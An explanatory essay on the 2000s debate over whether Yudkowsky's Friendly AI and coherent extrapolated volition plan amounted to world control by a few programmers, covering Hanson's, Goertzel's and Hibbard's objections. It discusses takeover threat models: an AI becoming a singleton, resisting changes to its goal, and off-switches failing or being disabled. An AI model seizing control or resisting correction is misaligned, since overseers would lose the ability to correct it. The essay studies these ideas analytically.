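# The charge that Friendly AI was a plan for world control by its programmers

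## The Singularity Institute's plan and the charges made against it

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, developed the idea in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he founded in 2000. The Institute proposed that a handful of programmers build the first superintelligence, before anyone else built one carelessly, and have it serve what all of humanity would want after fuller reflection. Robin Hanson, Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and others objected that a few people would still be deciding everyone's future, however fair the goal.

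### The Institute

The Institute used "the singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and its original purpose was to make that happen sooner. Brian and Sabine Atkins were its first funders. Yudkowsky then became worried that a superintelligence might harm humanity, and the Institute turned to making one safe.

In May 2004 the Institute still planned to build one. *The SIAI Voice*, its first bulletin to supporters, gave the aim as "to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence", an AI with abilities as broad as a person's (Emerson 2004). It would be a "seed AI", one that starts small and improves its own design. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. Tyler Emerson, who had been executive director for two months, was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a subsistence salary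 for Yudkowsky. The donations he acknowledged for March and April came to $8,600, plus $280 a month from five regular givers. He also wrote that the Institute's policy was not to begin a project that might threaten humanity's survival until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone.

The Singularity Institute grew modestly. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. At the start of 2008 it had a team of nine and a draft budget of about $391,000 for the year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sat on its board, and its advisors included the investor Peter Thiel and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Meanwhile, building an AI had become less of a priority. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that the Institute's research group was not then attempting any practical work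 on general AI, because its members thought a safe design had to come first.

The Institute kept its name until 30 January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the Summit the month before, and the two bodies agreed that the Institute would change its name to prevent confusion. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had told it they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. MIRI has since moved far from its 2004 plan and now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

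### From *Creating Friendly AI* to coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky set out the programme in two main texts. The earlier, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is nearly the length of a book and dates from June 2001. It defined Friendly AI by outward behaviour. An AI advanced enough to make real-world plans should benefit humans and not harm them, and should go on doing so however far it advances. That ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. Most of the text concerns how the AI's goals should be structured. Yudkowsky gave human readers a rough summary of what the goals should be, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that it would not do as an instruction to a machine. He was already considering that programmers might be mistaken, and wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right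 thing even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that was.

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI act on what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The programmers would write only an "initial dynamic", the first procedure for using knowledge of human minds to work out what humanity wants. The initial dynamic would replace itself if people turned out to want a different procedure, or shut down if they turned out to want no such AI at all.

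He treated the scheme as provisional, writing in the text that he might scrap it in 2005. He also thought that arguments about goals were a distraction. He considered the hardest problem to be designing a framework for the AI's goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species. Choosing something nice for the AI to do came second in his ranking, and keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself came last, because he thought it relatively straightforward in theory. He compared disputes over the content of Friendliness to planning the victory party before the revolution. His critics mostly wanted to discuss that content because of what the Institute expected to happen once somebody succeeded.

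### Why the first builder would set the course of the world

In a hard takeoff, one AI improves itself very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Bostrom, who introduced the term, wrote that a singleton can, among other things, prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Combined with Friendly AI, these ideas form an argument in five steps.

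1. An AI becomes able to improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it can add hardware as well. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that AIs might in this way pass the human level by an enormous margin, and quickly on a human timescale.
2. A fast rise turns a small lead into a vast one. Suppose, for illustration, that two teams are a year apart. If the climb from modest ability to superintelligence takes ten years, the second team has covered nine-tenths of it when the first arrives. If the climb takes a week, the first team has had a superintelligence for 51 weeks before the second team's AI begins to rise.
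3. The leader can make the lead permanent. Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever.
4. The AI keeps the goal it started with. Take a machine that ranks all possible futures by one fixed rule. A future in which somebody has changed the rule will usually rank badly by the present one, so the machine will resist the change. Yudkowsky recalled that this problem had struck him almost at once, and that it set him looking for a goal that could be corrected later.
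5. The goal in place at takeoff therefore governs everything afterwards, and whoever wrote it has set the course of the world.

The last step holds only for a team that has solved Friendly AI. Without a technical solution, Yudkowsky wrote, the designer's wishes "will be irrelevant to the outcome". An AI that had learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, which nobody intended. Programmers who failed at Friendly AI might end the world, but they would not control it. The charge of world control therefore applies only if the programmers succeed, and it mattered more when the Institute sounded more confident about the engineering.

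Yudkowsky did not think a team could escape the problem by being modest. He expected AI to be what he called a winner-take-all technology. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Hanson pressed him on the phrase and restated it as a technology whose first holder tends to gain "the option" of becoming a singleton. A team can decline that option, but the next team to get there can still take it and may be less scrupulous.

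Every step has doubters, and the second step has the most. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. Anyone who shares that expectation will see programmers ruling the world as a remote prospect.

### The people who objected

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read Yudkowsky's work closely. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*, the two were the main contributors to the group blog of that name, where they argued about AI in late 2008.

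Goertzel criticised the Institute's programme but was never in charge of it, though he was on good terms with the Institute and had held office there. In 2001 he was chief technology officer of an AI company, Webmind, and the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* carry his endorsement: "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In 2008 the Institute and his later company, Novamente, jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. Emerson (2008) used the title when he announced OpenCog to supporters in *February 2008 Update*. Goertzel still had it some time after the field's first conference on general AI in March of that year, judging by UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography on a university research group's site. By October 2010 he had given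 up the title and was an advisor. He explained that OpenCog was the only research he had directed there, and that other people had always run the rest.

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric who blogged against futurist movements, were further removed from the Institute. Yudkowsky did most of the arguing on the Institute's side. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director by January 2012, took up the disagreement with Goertzel in a long written exchange. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of what the two agreed on.

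### Four different charges

"A plan for world control by its programmers" can mean at least four things, and answering one of them may not answer the others.

The charge can mean that the programmers will slip in their own values, announcing a goal drawn from all humanity but, through ambition or bias, writing one closer to what they want themselves. Yudkowsky raised this danger against his own project in 2004, calling Friendly AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and he designed CEV and its safeguards largely to address it. A commenter named Chris raised it under *Singletons Rule OK*, saying that somebody has to write the initial constitution and asking why anyone should trust that person to turn down a crown as George Washington did. Yudkowsky replied that a well-made AI need not share the human tendency to be corrupted by power, but he granted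 that trusting the humans who set it up was "not simple". Hibbard's version concerned oversight. Emerson told the Institute's supporters that Hibbard thought a broad community of developers can provide a check that "a small, insular team" cannot. Emerson added that open development carries obvious risks of its own as the software grows more intelligent.

Another charge was that nobody had appointed the programmers to decide for humanity. Even if they were perfectly good and their code did exactly what they promised, they would still be choosing the procedure, the date and the population whose wishes count, on behalf of billions of people who had never heard of them. Goertzel made this charge in a mild form. He wanted researchers to build and study early AIs in the open, after which "humanity collectively plots the next steps", and he objected to halting work until the theory had satisfied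 "some elite group". He did not accuse anyone at the Institute of wanting power. Hibbard and Carrico took the objection further and placed the decision with democratic politics. Yudkowsky conceded the factual core of the charge: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But he disputed that this was a reproach, since anyone who builds a first superintelligence has to choose some starting point for it.

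Hanson argued in "Total Tech Wars" that if one group sets out to build a machine that will take over the world, everyone else has reason to fear it and perhaps to strike first. A kind goal does not help if outsiders cannot be sure of it. The attempt itself could therefore do harm before any superintelligence exists, and even if none ever does. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the post with the rest of their 2008 debate. In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson agreed that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose the kind they wanted, but he worried about the "total war" that creating one might require.

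The remaining charge is that humanity might have made its last free decision, even if the programmers were honest, everyone had consented and no war had broken out. Chris put this most starkly in the same comment, arguing that any singleton is an absolute power and that a tyrant will sooner or later capture it, with little hope that freedom ever revives. He would prefer "contending powers and lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton he could think of. Carrico's insistence on democratic politics is relevant to this fear as well as to the question of who appointed the programmers.

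The charge depends heavily on what sort of singleton one imagines. Bostrom's examples included a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Such a machine might do little more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed. But Bostrom also saw a danger, because a singleton that went bad would have no neighbours to overtake it or intervene, and its people could not leave as they can leave a single bad state.

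## The Friendly AI case: a goal drawn from everyone so that the programmers do not rule

The 2004 paper on CEV gives seven motives for the design. Yudkowsky made his remark about "ordinary shmucks" under the fourth, "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". He treated the programmers' equal vote as a matter of professional ethics. He thought programmers should do their job without undue influence and act as they would want somebody else to act in their place. He was exasperated that people took offence, and wrote that some were terrified that anyone should claim to be fair, "as if that were an excuse for not trying".

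The programmers would still have to choose a starting point, but Yudkowsky thought they could choose it well or badly. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the idea, he asks what the "least jerky" thing is that a builder could do. A builder would be a jerk if he declared himself God-Emperor because every choice is his own anyway, or if he gave everybody a volcano lair because he likes them. Carrying out people's spoken wishes to the letter would let them hurt themselves, and consulting only one's friends would wrong everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that doing what everybody would predictably agree on, if they knew what the AI knew, was about the best remaining option.

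### Why the programmers should not write down their own values

The obvious alternative was for the team to agree on a few good principles and build them into the AI. Yudkowsky called such lists "Four Great Moral Principles" or "Ten Commandments", and he objected to them for two reasons.

Yudkowsky objected to giving an AI a fixed list of moral principles partly because people who proposed such lists never planned for being wrong. People in 2004 could remember segregated buses, and he saw no reason to think that moral progress had stopped. Later generations might see some ordinary practice of the present as people now see slavery. A superintelligence with a fixed list would preserve the mistake for good, and humanity might "spend the rest of eternity" wishing that the programmers had done something else.

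The other complaint was that any list leaves things out. Suppose the value people place on a possible future x is a sum, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, with one term for each human drive. There are hundreds of drives, and Yudkowsky's illustration went up to U245. Programmers who copy the first ten into a machine will copy them imperfectly, as V1 to V10, and the machine will also give no weight to U11 through U245. If safety is on the list and liberty is not, the machine will give up any amount of liberty for a little more safety. Yudkowsky added that the formula is only a rough picture, because human psychology does not run on such functions.

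CEV takes its values from human minds instead. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An extrapolation of Fred's volition can go a short distance, to conclusions he would accept as soon as he heard them, or a medium distance, to conclusions he would accept only after long education and argument. It can also go so far that the present Fred would find the result incomprehensible.

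The AI would do this for everyone alive and look for places where the results agree, which Yudkowsky called coherence. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI would need much more agreement to push humanity into a particular future than to keep it out of one. If the extrapolated wishes turned out too chaotic to read, the AI was to stop safely instead of guessing.

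Within two days of drafting these weighing rules, he began to worry that people might find it too hard to get away from the programmers' original design if large changes always needed a compromise. He therefore moved the rules out of the required core and left them as something the first procedure might include, although this made the scheme less predictable.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message of 12 June, went further and tried to keep the AI itself from ruling. The AI would work out what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, a broader question than what it would want. An AI whose job was to satisfy human wants might alter people to make their wants easier to satisfy. An AI that treated its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's would have no separate job of satisfying wants. If it worked correctly, he wrote, its existence would be "transparent",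 so switching it on would simply put humanity's decision into effect. On that account, neither the programmers nor the AI would rule, but this depends entirely on the AI working correctly.

### Dennis, who thinks he should own the world

Some people objected to Yudkowsky that he could not be fair to everyone because people disagree about fairness. For example, someone named Dennis might think it fair for him to own the world and call CEV unfair because it would not give him the world.

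Yudkowsky noticed that this objection always came from third parties protesting on Dennis's behalf, never from Dennis himself. He asked them what they wanted done about it, but said he would delete the adviser's own name from any advice before looking at it. "Give the world to me" would then become a general policy of giving the world to whoever demands it. Even an utterly selfish adviser has no reason to recommend that policy, since somebody else would probably get the world. The best general advice such an adviser can give is to ignore these demands.

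This works against Dennis. It does not establish that every living human should have an equal vote, because an adviser can favour himself without using his name. For example, a rich man can recommend that influence follow wealth. The political philosopher John Rawls dealt with this by having people choose principles without knowing their own position in society, which hides much more than a name, but his approach still leaves open who should be among the choosers.

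A commenter on the Arbital page made much the same point with a list of rival rules. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now living. Bob wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. None of these rules mentions anyone by name. The commenter also doubted that equal weight would keep the peace, one of its supposed advantages, because it would sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to obstruct the project.

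Yudkowsky answered that "everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. If living people would want animals or the dead included after reflection, the AI will include them later, whereas building them in at the start would make a possible mistake permanent. He added that animals and the dead cannot withdraw political support from the project, but this argument about power also applies to infants and uncontacted tribes. He included them anyway, partly because they will be present in the future, which is also true of many animals, and partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. The boundary is a reasonable place to start, but it rests more on convenience and ordinary decency than on the argument about Dennis.

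Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the problem in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a dialogue about three people who find a pie in a forest. One of them, Zaire, wants half of it. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was writing for people who asked him "Friendly to who?". A reader called Dynamically Linked asked why Zaire should not divide himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and merge again. The joke matters for a future in which minds can copy themselves, because "equal shares" then has no meaning until somebody settles who counts as one person. In the 2004 paper, the programmers settle this once, by starting from the humans who exist, and leave every later change to the extrapolated population.

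### The al-Qaeda programmers

People also asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would fail like anybody else who had not solved the technical problem. The solar system would fill with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of smiling faces, and everyone would die either way. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, because he thought they were more likely to build an AI first.

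In his longer answer he imagined terrorists brilliant enough to succeed. They keep all their beliefs, including the wish to destroy Israel and the United States, but they are cautious and fear that some error they cannot see will spoil the glorious future of Islam. One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheist American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice would keep even him from ruining everything.

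A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and carry it out. That is useless because he would never accept it. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from a fundamental mistake, and a way to persuade him to take it. Their only persuasive argument is that he would want them to follow the same advice, so they should follow it themselves.

Yudkowsky then applied the test to himself, asking what he would tell the terrorists to do and resolving to do the same. He thought they would advise him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a wiser one. Still fearing that his errors ran too deep, they would also want him to include other people. They could not ask him to include only Muslims, so they would have to settle for the whole world. Because he reckoned that only about a quarter of the world was Muslim, he thought they might ask for extrapolation to a medium distance,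 which they would expect to be far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam.

The argument shows that a team can treat its own convictions as possibly mistaken without giving them up, and it rules out any plan to build in what the team believes. It is less clear whether the argument leads to CEV in particular, because other advice passes the same test. Each side might tell the other not to build the machine at all, or to leave every community alone in its own territory. Yudkowsky's reply to the first suggestion was that somebody careless would build one anyway, but that is a forecast unrelated to the symmetry between the two sides. The second suggestion needs a separate answer, which he gave when a libertarian pressed him.

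The terrorists also accept the bargain because they expect the outcome to favor them. They believe that people who know more will become Muslims, and Yudkowsky presumably believed otherwise. On Arbital he compared this to two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could agree to one that weighs the evidence. He conceded that such agreement is easier while the answer is unknown. A group that already suspected its way of life would not survive the extrapolation would have much less reason to agree.

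When two teams might each finish first, both gain from a policy of including everyone, but a team that is far ahead has only decency as a reason to adopt one. Yudkowsky thought that a determined altruist could always find a way to cooperate. Yet in the hard takeoff he described, one team pulls irretrievably ahead, which is when self-interest gives it the least reason to cooperate. He wrote that he did not know whether projects would have anything to fight over once one excluded those run by a Dennis and those too reckless to fear their own flaws. He knew of no more than one project with the necessary moral caution. The heading over this passage is about not giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic, and Hanson pressed the danger of such a fight four years later.

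### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky set rules for the programmers because their good intentions at the start would count for little if they could adjust the result afterwards. The main rule lets them stop a CEV but not alter it to get an outcome they prefer. Before the final, irrevocable step, the team may vote to dissolve the AI, or any member may refuse to go on. Yudkowsky counted altering a running CEV to get a preferred outcome as taking over the world, even if the change seemed an obvious improvement. After the final step, the programmers would have no special role.

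He justified the asymmetry by saying that a team that stops leaves humanity no worse off than before. But by his own account, every improvement in computers brought careless teams closer to succeeding, with fatal results, and humanity would still face those teams after a halt. A team could also steer the outcome by repeatedly stopping and restarting with a new design until it liked the result. He recognized this risk and suggested a limit of about three attempts.

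The same rule excluded a built-in Bill of Rights. Yudkowsky guessed that the procedure replacing the initial dynamic would contain one that might bind humanity forever. But he would not write it himself, because he said that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

It also excluded giving extra weight to the wise. Samantha Atkins (not Sabine Atkins, the Institute's early funder) suggested that the most desirable goal might belong to a rare individual or group, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that CEV is meant to work out exactly what people would come to want. He objected to starting from the wise because somebody has to identify them. Programmers who write their own definition of wisdom and kindness into the AI, and have it search for leaders who fit, are "taking over the world by proxy", as al-Qaeda's programmers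 would be if they named their own wise men. CEV permits weighting votes by wisdom if humanity would choose that on reflection, though he strongly disliked the idea because it seemed to him like taking the vote away from people. And if even the best people are not good enough as they are, he argued, the AI will have to extrapolate them too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone.

### The Last Judge

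The programmers might have made a mistake that only shows in the outcome, but if they look at the outcome before the final step, they may be tempted to interfere. Yudkowsky suggested that they might appoint a Last Judge, a person picked for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to let the AI proceed or 0 to stop it. On Arbital he described one way to enforce this limit, in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nothing else about the outcome can reach the programmers.

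Yudkowsky was not sure that the plan needed a judge. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until it visibly works better than you do, and he thought the finished theory would make clear what sort of check was enough. But a judge from the present may be horrified by a good future. Yudkowsky imagined an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was worth it if it led to this. Something in humanity's future is therefore bound to horrify people now, however well things go. The judge has to tell whether the horror comes from a failed machine or from moral progress, and Yudkowsky did not expect to get ten such questions out of ten right himself.

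The Last Judge's one bit, which can only approve the extrapolation or call it off, also conveys very little. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a message to a mailing list on the singularity, posed the case in which the extrapolation could settle into any of several end states, depending on circumstances. Would the Last Judge then call it off? A judge who thought one end state good and another bad could not express that with one bit, and being able to express it would let the judge steer the outcome.

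*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* collects ways in which the safeguard might fail altogether. The switch might not work. Reckless people, sure that they had found the right goal, might remove it. A careful team racing a dangerous rival might disable a switch that kept stopping the launch, on the reasonable but mistaken guess that it was broken. All of these apply to the judge of 2004, but the essay's most elaborate case does not, because it assumes that the switch belongs to an *extrapolated* person. In that case, the procedure is meant to extrapolate a man called Steve but, because it rests on a wrong assumption about what a human mind is, produces a mind that is not quite a continuation of his. This mind knows that it did not come from a human, feels uncomfortable about vetoing a human project, and so approves an AI that will hurt Steve. A living judge would avoid that failure,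 but would see the outcome with all the prejudices of the present. The essay does not object to having a switch, but warns that designers may come to rely on it, like a driver who thinks a seatbelt makes crashes harmless.

The Last Judge would hold a power that no one else on Earth had, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of equal votes. Yudkowsky could accept this because the judge could only prevent an outcome. That power protects humanity from a disastrous CEV but gives the judge no way to bring about a future of his own choosing.

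### A majority of selfish people

Yudkowsky considered the possibility that most people are not very nice. In his example, only 20% of humanity cares about fairness, even after extrapolation, and the other 80% is selfish. The majority would not vote for its own misery, but it might pass a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them, because the rule would not harm the majority. The 80% might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%, or make the 20% selfish too. "As I currently construe CEV, this is a real possibility", he wrote.

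He thought it unlikely, though he called his own grounds for thinking so worthless. His better argument was that people who fear humanity is rotten are comparing it with something nicer, and that nicer picture exists in a human mind. CEV extrapolates the part of a person that looks at a bad outcome and says "yuck", not the part that imagined the outcome. This answers the pessimist who thinks everyone is rotten, because the pessimist's own disgust shows that at least one person is not. It does little for the 20%, because CEV accurately includes their disgust but the majority outvotes them.

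He also would not adjust the procedure to rule such outcomes out. An adjustment would add complexity, and with it more room for error, and might exclude something that made more sense than he realised. He saw no point in having CEV if the programmers were going to make sure it came out "right", although the Last Judge could still stop it.

Minorities who care strongly may do better than this suggests, because coherence depends partly on how much people care. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argued that animal-rights activists need not seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that cared intensely could prevail. He had in mind something like Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different moral views bargain and can use their limited influence on what matters most to them.

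But Thomas Cederborg found a problem with bargaining. In Bostrom's original version, if talks fail, one delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Counting heaven as 1, the other 99% would then face a 99% chance of gaining at most 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, which averages at most −0.01 (0.99 − 1). They would do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to harm them, even though the lottery treats everyone equally.

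Yudkowsky had not proposed that lottery in 2004. In a 2023 note he agreed with Cederborg that nobody should start from it, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV. The episode supports his earlier warning about programmers who trust their own first draft. It also shows that a detail of the procedure can look neutral and still greatly affect the outcome.

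### The libertarian's objection

Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that the passage about the 80% made him very uncomfortable, though he could not say why. Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner was uncomfortable because he felt certain things were wrong whatever anyone thought of them, and CEV made them subject to a vote. But an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who perceive one, Yudkowsky argued, and most people might turn out not to perceive it. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him if he did not share it.

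Rovner answered that he meant individuals' power over themselves, not over Yudkowsky. He concluded that he must be a pure libertarian and that he was troubled by the coercion CEV could exert over individuals. Yudkowsky replied that ruling out such coercion in advance would mean seizing power over everyone: "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do." When Rovner protested that libertarians do not impose their views on others, Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

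That retort is a little too quick. Rovner was asking for a world in which nobody could impose on anyone else, and it is odd to call this an imposition on the people it stops. But somebody would still have to install such a world, and it would bind people who wanted a different one. Yudkowsky's better argument concerned which mistakes humanity could undo. If the AI begins with a collective procedure and people would prefer to go their separate ways, the collective can vote to give each person an independent future. If the AI begins by giving every individual a separate vote over a separate future, no one has the power to change the rules for all, so an error in those rules lasts forever. He called this a one-way hatch, and said he would have advocated the individual procedure if the hatch had opened the other way.

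The individual procedure would need a great many rules from the start, including rules for who counts as an individual and what happens to infants. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, so a machine that followed only the infant's wishes might turn it into something else. Alzheimer's patients raise a similar problem, since they might not want to be rescued in the way others would want for them. Yudkowsky did not claim to know what was right in these cases, and he wanted to avoid deciding them for everyone before the machine had started.

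The argument shows that a collective can become a society of free individuals, but not that it will. It can also become the tyranny of the 80%, which may be just as permanent. The hatch therefore supports Yudkowsky's choice only if bad rules are a greater danger than bad majorities. He admitted that, even allowing for this argument, he was wrong if libertarianism was correct. He had once been a libertarian of the strictest kind, opposed to the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure. If he later found that he belonged to a libertarian 5% and had thrown away the one chance to free humanity, he wrote, "the hell with it", since that was better than being dead.

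Yudkowsky later gave the fair-minded minority more protection than he had offered Rovner. In his Arbital version, the AI extrapolates everybody, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. The contributors' extrapolated selves give a single yes or no to the result. If they say no, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power, and the contributors vote once more. A second no shuts the AI down. Yudkowsky argued that nobody has to run a machine they would regret having built. The vote still gives the people who built and paid for the machine an off switch that no one outside the project has. By then Yudkowsky had also stopped recommending CEV for anybody's first AI. He thought a first AI should do some limited task that removed the immediate danger, and that rival groups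 could agree in advance to implement CEV next.

### Who is responsible for the rescue

Samantha Atkins agreed that saving humanity from itself would be wonderful, but she said the solution would still come from outside, as an "alien 'gift'" to fix what people could not fix themselves. She asked why humanity should not improve itself instead.

Yudkowsky answered that CEV would give people breathing space to grow up. He hoped it would provide something like emergency first aid, and perhaps a few background rules that anyone could learn, without running individual lives. As people became wiser, their actual votes would count for more and their extrapolated votes for less, until they could govern themselves directly. He also wrote that a CEV has no moral authority, so people need not agree with it, and that he would feel free to disagree with his own.

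As for the fix coming from outside, he told her to assign moral responsibility for it to the Singularity Institute and its donors. Because they were human and had intended that "a bunch of stuff get fixed", he counted the result as humanity solving its own problems, at least on a highly abstract level. He thought particular choices within a CEV would be hard to trace to anyone.

This shows that "alien" is the wrong word, but it does less to answer the objection about consent, because by the same reasoning almost anything that a few humans do to the rest is something humanity does to itself. The donors and programmers would be responsible for the rescue happening at all, and people who had never heard of them would have to live with it. Yudkowsky's protection for those people is that the AI shuts itself down if humanity, on reflection, would not want it, but the refusal that counts is one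 the AI predicts. He held humans to a stricter standard in their dealings with each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's true will while Fred protests. He exempted the AI on the grounds that people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of meddling, while a well-built machine need not have either fault. That exemption covers the AI's judgement of what Fred would want, but not the programmers' decision to switch it on while Fred is still protesting, because they are human, like the politician.

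## Robin Hanson: building an AI to take over the world invites war, whatever its goal

If Fred hears that a small team is about to switch on a machine that will settle his future, he may do more than protest and try to stop them, if he has the means. Hanson warned of this danger in the Overcoming Bias posts of November and December 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints with their comments. His argument concerns how everybody else will react to the attempt, so it does not accuse the programmers of selfishness and applies even if their goal is excellent.

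### Total tech war

On 29 November, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson described a mindset in which people are convinced that the other side will accept only total victory and that one side's gain is the other's loss. They therefore refuse to cooperate, devote everything they have to growing and fighting, and tolerate little dissent or comfort on their own side.

Rivals can see almost any technology this way, and acting on that view makes it true. Suppose two firms could both profit from a new kind of engine. The first firm's managers decide that the second is trying to take the whole market, so they stop sharing results and try to cut off its suppliers. The second firm's managers take this as proof that the first is trying to destroy them, and they retaliate. Each side is now right about the other, although the engine didn't force them to fight.

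Hanson therefore wanted Yudkowsky to place AI on a scale with familiar technologies and explain why he thought it was so much more extreme. The milder phrase "winner take all" did not reassure him. If everything was at stake, he wrote, that was total war, and it made little difference to the losers whether the winners shot them or starved them.

Yudkowsky protested that Hanson, not he, had brought up total war. Yudkowsky had been talking about one project making a large jump in ability, and Hanson had inferred war from that. He compared the situation to a libertarian who joins a conversation among socialist friends and is shocked that they want babies to starve, though none of them has mentioned babies. The libertarian may be right about what socialism does to the food supply, but he should notice that his friends don't share that belief.

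Yudkowsky could also cite his 2004 argument that altruistic projects can cooperate, but that argument applies only to teams that accept CEV. The programmers' goal is very abstract, but that does not make a government, church or company that wants something else any safer.

Hanson said he had only been expressing "mild horror" at encouraging total war. He had expected others to share that horror, but it seemed they did not.

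### Whether a world without a singleton would be better

Yudkowsky replied on 30 November in *Singletons Rule OK*. He said that a project with the option of becoming a singleton might not shoot or starve anybody. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would certainly use the option, because taking everything might be worth 1,000 to it and trading peacefully only 10. But he argued that other possible minds, given the same option, would not kill people, tell them how to live or even secretly meddle with them.

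Yudkowsky then asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan for what to do if an unwelcome claim turns out to be true. Somebody without such a plan may resist good evidence because the conclusion is unbearable. His own was that if no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want uploads, people whose minds run on computers, to set up a constitution for all computing, with a majority vote in ultimate control. He wanted some kind of world order in either case, because he found a future without one "obviously abhorrent".

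Part of Yudkowsky's reason was the waste he expected without a singleton. Where many parties can each attack any other, they spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, settlers race to use up whatever they reach first, and the race favours those who give up everything else for speed. Hanson had written papers about both futures. Yudkowsky did not take that as approval, but he could not see why Hanson seemed to dislike singletons as much as their absence.

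He was also thinking of cruelty, and imagined the mental descendant of a real serial killer owning a star-powered computer with a septillion captive minds inside it and enough weapons to keep rescuers away. Reliably preventing this requires some way to stop people from doing certain things with their own computers. He allowed that this might not require a singleton, as long as certain rules held everywhere and lasted.

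A reader called Russell thought that even a bright five-year-old could solve the serial killer problem. He proposed that "a hundred concerned neighbors" could threaten the man with star-powered lasers. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts in the debate, replied that punishing strangers uses up resources, so settlers who do it will lose ground to settlers who do not. Russell suggested that the punishers could replace those resources by seizing the offender's property. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know about the crimes, since nobody can detect tortured minds from outside a star system. Russell answered that a healthy society could keep verifiable accounts of roughly what people did with their resources.

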